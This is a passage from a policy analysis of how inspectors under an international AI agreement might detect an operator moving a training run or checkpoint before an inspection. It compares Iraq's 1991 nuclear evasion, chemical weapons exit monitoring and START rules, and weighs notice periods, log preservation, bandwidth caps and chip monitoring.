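A checkpoint is the best evidence of a training run's content, because inspectors could load it and test the model. Baker and colleagues point out that, whatever the rule, much of the work of verification is identifying the models, data and code that the chips used, and then testing them. But operators routinely delete old checkpoints to free up storage, so a missing checkpoint proves nothing unless a rule required the operator to keep it.

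What employees know about a run is harder to erase than files. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs and interviews relatively simple and ready to use, but their success depends on how many people know about the violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie. Payments may help. Wasil and colleagues cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that their information leads to. In one 2016 case, three people who exposed the misuse of customer funds at Merrill Lynch shared $83 million. A government could stop employees from contacting a foreign agency, so Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors meet them regularly in person. Moving a run may also create new witnesses, because staff at the receiving site have to clear other jobs and start the new one.

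### What inspectors found in Iraq in 1991

Iraq had started moving evidence of its secret uranium program before inspectors arrived, and the case is well documented. In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its nuclear weapons material and sent the IAEA to inspect it. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) describes what followed. Thorne was on the IAEA team that planned the inspections, and he led one of them.

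The first inspectors reached the Tuwaitha research center in May and found bombed buildings with no equipment left. Some buildings seemed to have been damaged further after the bombing, and someone had scattered debris from elsewhere to cover traces of earlier work. The inspectors also found signs of burned records. A second site, Tarmiya, looked much the same, but its huge demand for electricity and many identical distribution cabinets did not fit Iraq's claim that it had made transformers there. Veterans of the US wartime bomb program later studied the inspectors' photographs of Tarmiya. Together with new intelligence, the photographs pointed to calutrons, machines that enrich uranium with large magnets.

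Reconnaissance photographs showed that Iraqis had dug up and removed large discs near Tuwaitha just after the first inspectors left. The discs turned out to be calutron magnets. The next team followed the magnets to the Abu Gharaib army barracks, where Iraq refused the inspectors entry on 23 and 25 June, according to the United Nations' *UN Team Carries out Inspections*. When they got in on 26 June, the equipment was gone.

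On 28 June the team went without warning to another military camp, at Al Falluja. Guards again refused to let them in, but two inspectors climbed a nearby water tower and saw a convoy leaving through a rear exit. Two others drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with the equipment. Iraqi troops fired warning shots to keep the team away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraqis Fire Shots to Bar U.N. Look at Suspect Site* (1991). *United Nations Report* (1991), a news bulletin from the same day, cites the head of the UN commission on Iraq's weapons and confirms that the inspectors photographed the trucks.

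Nine days later, under threat of tighter sanctions, Iraq handed over a list of its equipment and the locations. Most of the equipment was buried in the desert. Iraq had tried to blow up some of the magnets, but the metal was too thick. In September, inspectors seized documents from two buildings in Baghdad. When they refused to give the documents back, Iraqi authorities held the inspectors in a parking lot for three days and nights. One of the documents, a progress report, established that Iraq had been developing a nuclear weapon.

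Iraq had about three days to clear the barracks at Abu Gharaib. An operator with a prepared site could probably move a training run the size of Kimi K3 in about an hour, and inspectors would have no convoy to photograph. The surprise visit to Al Falluja worked because the equipment was too bulky to move unseen, so its success is weak evidence that a surprise visit would catch a training run.

The other evidence from Iraq has closer counterparts in a data center, but each is weaker. Tarmiya's electricity supply looked suspicious because it didn't match the site's declared purpose, whereas inspectors would expect an AI data center to use a lot of power. Documents could matter as much as they did in Iraq if they survive, but a checkpoint is far easier to destroy than one of Iraq's magnets.

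The inspectors in Iraq also had unusual powers. The Security Council had imposed the inspections on a defeated state, and the US president did not rule out military action when Iraq obstructed them. A voluntary agreement between governments would probably give inspectors much less support.

### Why the chemical weapons rules would miss a move

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a procedure to stop evidence from leaving a site before inspectors get inside. According to the text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the host must start recording every vehicle that leaves the requested perimeter within 12 hours after the inspectors land. It can use traffic logs, photographs or video. When the inspectors reach the perimeter, they take over the monitoring and may search departing vehicles under managed access.

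This procedure, called exit monitoring, has two weaknesses for AI. It covers land, air and water vehicles but not data links, and it starts late. If inspectors give the minimum notice of 12 hours before landing, recording may not begin until 24 hours after the host learns which site they want to see. Under the middle estimates, a run could have moved to a prepared site or a working one by then.

The treaty lets the two sides agree on extra monitoring, including sensors. In principle, that could include a meter on the fiber links, but the host would have to consent during the inspection. An AI agreement would need to require the meter beforehand.

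Inspectors may also take air, soil and wastewater samples as soon as they reach the perimeter. These samples can reveal residues from chemical production, but computation leaves no such residue. The nearest equivalent would be measuring the site's heat or power use from outside, which would show only what the site was doing at that moment.

Managed access causes a different problem, because it lets the host cover its computers or log them off. The host must then make every reasonable effort to address the inspectors' concern in another way, and it may not use these rights to conceal a violation. At a chemical plant, it could lift part of a cover or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway, but in a data center neither would show what a rack had been computing.

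Negotiators would therefore have to decide what a host must show when it keeps its computers closed to inspectors. The treaty lets inspectors choose a share of the buildings at random instead of seeing all of them, and an AI agreement could let them choose days from the site's records in the same way. If a forbidden run occupied 60 of the last 100 days, the chance that five randomly chosen days would all miss it is less than 1%. This works only if the records are complete and genuine.

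### Which rules would help?

| Measure | Effect on the hours | Cost | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter notice | Two hours could beat a move to a working site, but perhaps not to a prepared one | Inspectors stationed near the sites | Less time to protect unrelated secrets |
| Ban on moving a run after notice | None if the operator ignores it | Low, apart from interrupted business | Inspectors can't see a breach without records |
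| Preserving logs | None | Low | The host writes the logs |
| Recording outgoing data | None | A trusted meter on every link | It reveals patterns in ordinary business |
| Capping outgoing data | Can stretch a transfer from minutes to days | High for sites that serve customers | A cap low enough to work may block lawful uses |
| Permanent monitoring of declared chips | Removes the notice period | High | Rivals could learn secrets |
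| Inspecting linked sites together | None, but leaves fewer places to resume | Several teams at once | It affects sites that nobody suspects |

#### Shorter notice

The nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia reduced warning time by letting inspectors withhold the name of the site until they had arrived. The two countries signed START in 1991 and its replacement, New START, in April 2010, after START expired in December 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*. Under the US State Department's *START Treaty Inspection Protocol*, inspectors named the site only after reaching the point of entry. Under New START's *Annex on Inspection Activities*, they had up to four hours after landing to name it. When a team went straight on to a second inspection, the host had to bring it to the new site within 24 hours of learning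 the site's name.

This sequence would help less with AI than it did with missiles. Few data centers could hold a very large run, so a government hiding one might guess which site the inspectors would visit as soon as they landed. Even if it waited until they named the site, 24 hours would be enough time to move the run to a prepared site.

Cutting the notice to two hours would require inspectors to live near the data centers. Governments would object that this left too little time for the preparation that the British trial inspections showed was necessary. Supporters can reply that data centers could do much of that preparation once, in advance. They can also argue that short notice is worth having even if the run is always gone before inspectors arrive, because stopping a run takes minutes, while making false records consistent probably takes much longer.

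#### A ban on movement

START and New START also had "pre-inspection restrictions", which applied to a site once inspectors had named it. Under New START, inspectors could read the serial number on every non-deployed missile that was at the site when the restrictions took effect, which was before the inspectors arrived.

START had a further rule for bombers, which can leave a base quickly for ordinary reasons. If fewer than 70% of a base's bombers would be there during the first 20 hours of an inspection, the host had to say so before the inspectors set out. The inspectors could then go anyway, choose another site, or cancel without using up one of their yearly inspections. If they went, the host had to name the airfield where each absent bomber was, if that airfield was in the host's territory.

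A similar rule for AI could forbid an operator from sending checkpoints out of a named site or resuming that site's runs elsewhere until the inspection ends. The ban on resuming runs covers operators that already have a copy of the checkpoint at another site. If an operator had moved a run shortly before the notice, it would have to say where the run went. The rule shouldn't require runs to continue, since hardware faults would make honest operators break it several times a day.

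Such a ban would be a small burden, although companies would have to pause some backups and transfers for several days. It would not slow down anyone who ignored it. Unlike a missile, a training run also has no serial number and can be in more than one place at once. Supporters can reply that the ban would make a lawful act a violation, which inspectors might be able to prove from network records even if they never establish what the run was for.

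Negotiators should not copy New START's exemption for roads between separate parts of a facility. Those roads did not count as part of the inspection site, and the movement restrictions did not apply to a vehicle on them until it arrived. A missile on such a road would still arrive somewhere inspectors could check, but the equivalent in an AI agreement would exempt the fiber links between a company's data centers, which are the route the rule is meant to cover.

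#### Preserving logs

A duty to preserve records would not slow a move, but it would make moving less useful because the evidence would stay behind. Once notified of an inspection, the operator could not delete any records, including job logs, network logs, power readings and checkpoints. By contrast, the chemical weapons rules only require the host to tell inspectors which records are available.

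Storage is cheap enough that cost is no real objection. If the site saved 100 bytes about each of 100,000 chips every ten seconds, that would come to

100,000 chips × 8,640 readings × 100 bytes ≈ 86 GB a day,

or 7.8 TB over 90 days. Keeping one K3-sized checkpoint a week for the same period would take about 360 TB. Both are small compared with the 1,500 TB of images and video in the earlier example.

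An agreement would have to require good records at all times, because a rule that took effect only on notice would come too late if the operator had never kept them. The stronger objection is that the host writes its own logs and could falsify them. As a partial remedy, the operator could send the verifier a short fingerprint of its logs every hour. The fingerprint reveals almost nothing about the logs, but any later change to them would produce a different one. The verifier could therefore check whether the logs had been altered since the fingerprint was sent, but not whether they were accurate when written.

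A verifier could test whether logs were true by rerunning samples of the declared work. Baker and colleagues list several problems that researchers still have to solve first, including how to detect code and data designed to fool such a test and how to build small computing clusters that both sides trust. Checking the logs against the utility's meter is cruder but possible now.

Missing logs would still be informative if the agreement defined how to interpret them. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, a refusal to cooperate can count as a sign of a real violation, and that a treaty can make the refusal itself a violation. Under such a rule, an operator that deleted its records after receiving notice would be in breach, whatever the records contained. Of the useful rules listed, this one would probably require the fewest resources.

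#### Recording or capping outgoing data

A meter on each outgoing link could record how much data leaves, without reading it. It would show a transfer of 28 TB, but not whether it was a checkpoint or a video collection. Companies might object that traffic volumes reveal when they train models and how many customers they have. The meter would also have to be secure, because the host physically controls the building. Baker and colleagues think that both sides could vet such devices and add them to existing chips, although suitable ones still have to be designed and made. Their version would also analyze the traffic between chips, which is harder than measuring its volume.

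A cap would limit the rate of the link itself. For each period, the table shows the highest rate at which a transfer would last that long.

| Data to send | 24 hours | 48 hours | 120 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| K3-sized checkpoint (28 TB) | 2.6 Gbps | 1.3 Gbps | 0.52 Gbps |
| 10-trillion-parameter checkpoint (100 TB) | 9.3 Gbps | 4.6 Gbps | 1.9 Gbps |
| K3's 2-byte weights only (5.6 TB) | 0.52 Gbps | 0.26 Gbps | 0.10 Gbps |

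These rates may be too low for ordinary business. If each of 100,000 chips generated 1,000 tokens a second for customers (an illustrative figure), the site would send out 3.2 Gbps of text at 4 bytes per token. A cap that allowed this would let a K3-sized checkpoint leave in 19 hours. Images and video would need much more bandwidth.

The cap would also have to be permanent. If it began only when notice was given, an operator could resume from a copy sent earlier. Under a permanent limit of 0.52 Gbps, any complete copy of K3's checkpoint at another site would be at least five days old when it finished arriving, so an operator who resumed from it would have to repeat about five days of work.

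The caps that Scher and Thiergart favor would apply to small groups of chips. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to one another but a slow one to everything else, fast enough to send text but not training updates. They think this would take only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would need physical access but not access to the code. But a site with 100,000 chips has about 780 such groups, so holding the whole site to 0.52 Gbps would limit each group to about 83 kilobytes a second.

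Reinforcement learning weakens the case for caps. Much of its computation goes into generating answers, which are small as text, so splitting it between sites requires far less traffic than splitting pre-training. A cap that prevented distributed pre-training could therefore leave distributed reinforcement learning possible. It would still slow the transfer of a complete checkpoint, so caps are better suited to delaying a move than to preventing distributed training in general.

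#### Permanent monitoring of declared chips

If inspectors or their instruments are always at a site, there is no notice period to exploit. This was the arrangement under START at factories that assembled mobile long-range missiles. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, on the Federation of American Scientists website, explains that any vehicle or container large enough to hold a missile, or in some cases its first stage, could leave only through one exit, where monitors watched it. This helped each side count the other's new missiles.

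The method worked because a missile is large, so the monitors could ignore anything smaller. Data centers have no comparable exit to watch, so monitors would have to track what the chips do. According to Baker and colleagues, security features inside the chips could give the clearest view, but they pose unsolved technical problems, and some existing chips might need replacing. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor beside each AI chip that could save snapshots of the chip's memory and control which other chips it connects to. Its enclosure would destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. In 2024 they thought developers could design and test one version in under two years and add it to existing chips.

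Staff alone could cover only the largest sites. START allowed each side to list up to 300 monitors. Divided among the 99 data centers that Epoch AI tracks, that would be about three per site, too few to watch them around the clock. Divided among ten sites, it would be 30 per site.

The main objection to monitoring is that monitors or their devices could be used to steal models, which are worth far more to a rival than a count of missiles. Baker and colleagues also warn that verification could concentrate information and power in whoever runs it. They propose limiting monitoring to projects that use thousands of chips for months, analyzing the data in ways that keep it confidential, and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

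Permanent monitoring is the only one of these measures that deals with relocation directly. If a run moved between two monitored sites, the verifier would have records from both. If it moved to secret chips, the records would cover the time before it left. But Baker and colleagues expect that operators could get around the technical versions of this monitoring until research has advanced considerably, so a first agreement would have to rely more on people and preserved records.

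#### Inspecting linked sites together

Inspectors could also visit the likely receiving sites at the same time as the source site. START had a comparable rule for mobile missile launchers, which sometimes left their bases for exercises. After an exercise, the other side could inspect up to 40% of the bases involved, chosen at random, to check that the launchers had returned or that the host could account for them.

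Inspecting the same 40% of data centers would give inspectors a 40% chance of including the one site where a run had resumed. Visiting every linked site would take many inspectors. The fictional chemical weapons inspection used 30 people for one complex, so inspecting five sites at once would take 150, more than a third of the 400 inspectors that START allowed on each side's list. The owners of the other sites would object that nobody had accused them of anything, and inspecting a site in another country would require that government's consent.

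Supporters of joint inspections can answer that a company with fast private links between its sites already uses them as one system, so suspicion about one site reasonably extends to all of them. A cheaper version would send inspectors only to the suspected site and require every linked site to provide its electricity and network records for the same days. A large transfer out of one site should appear in another site's records as an arrival, and inspectors could use any mismatch to decide where to go next.
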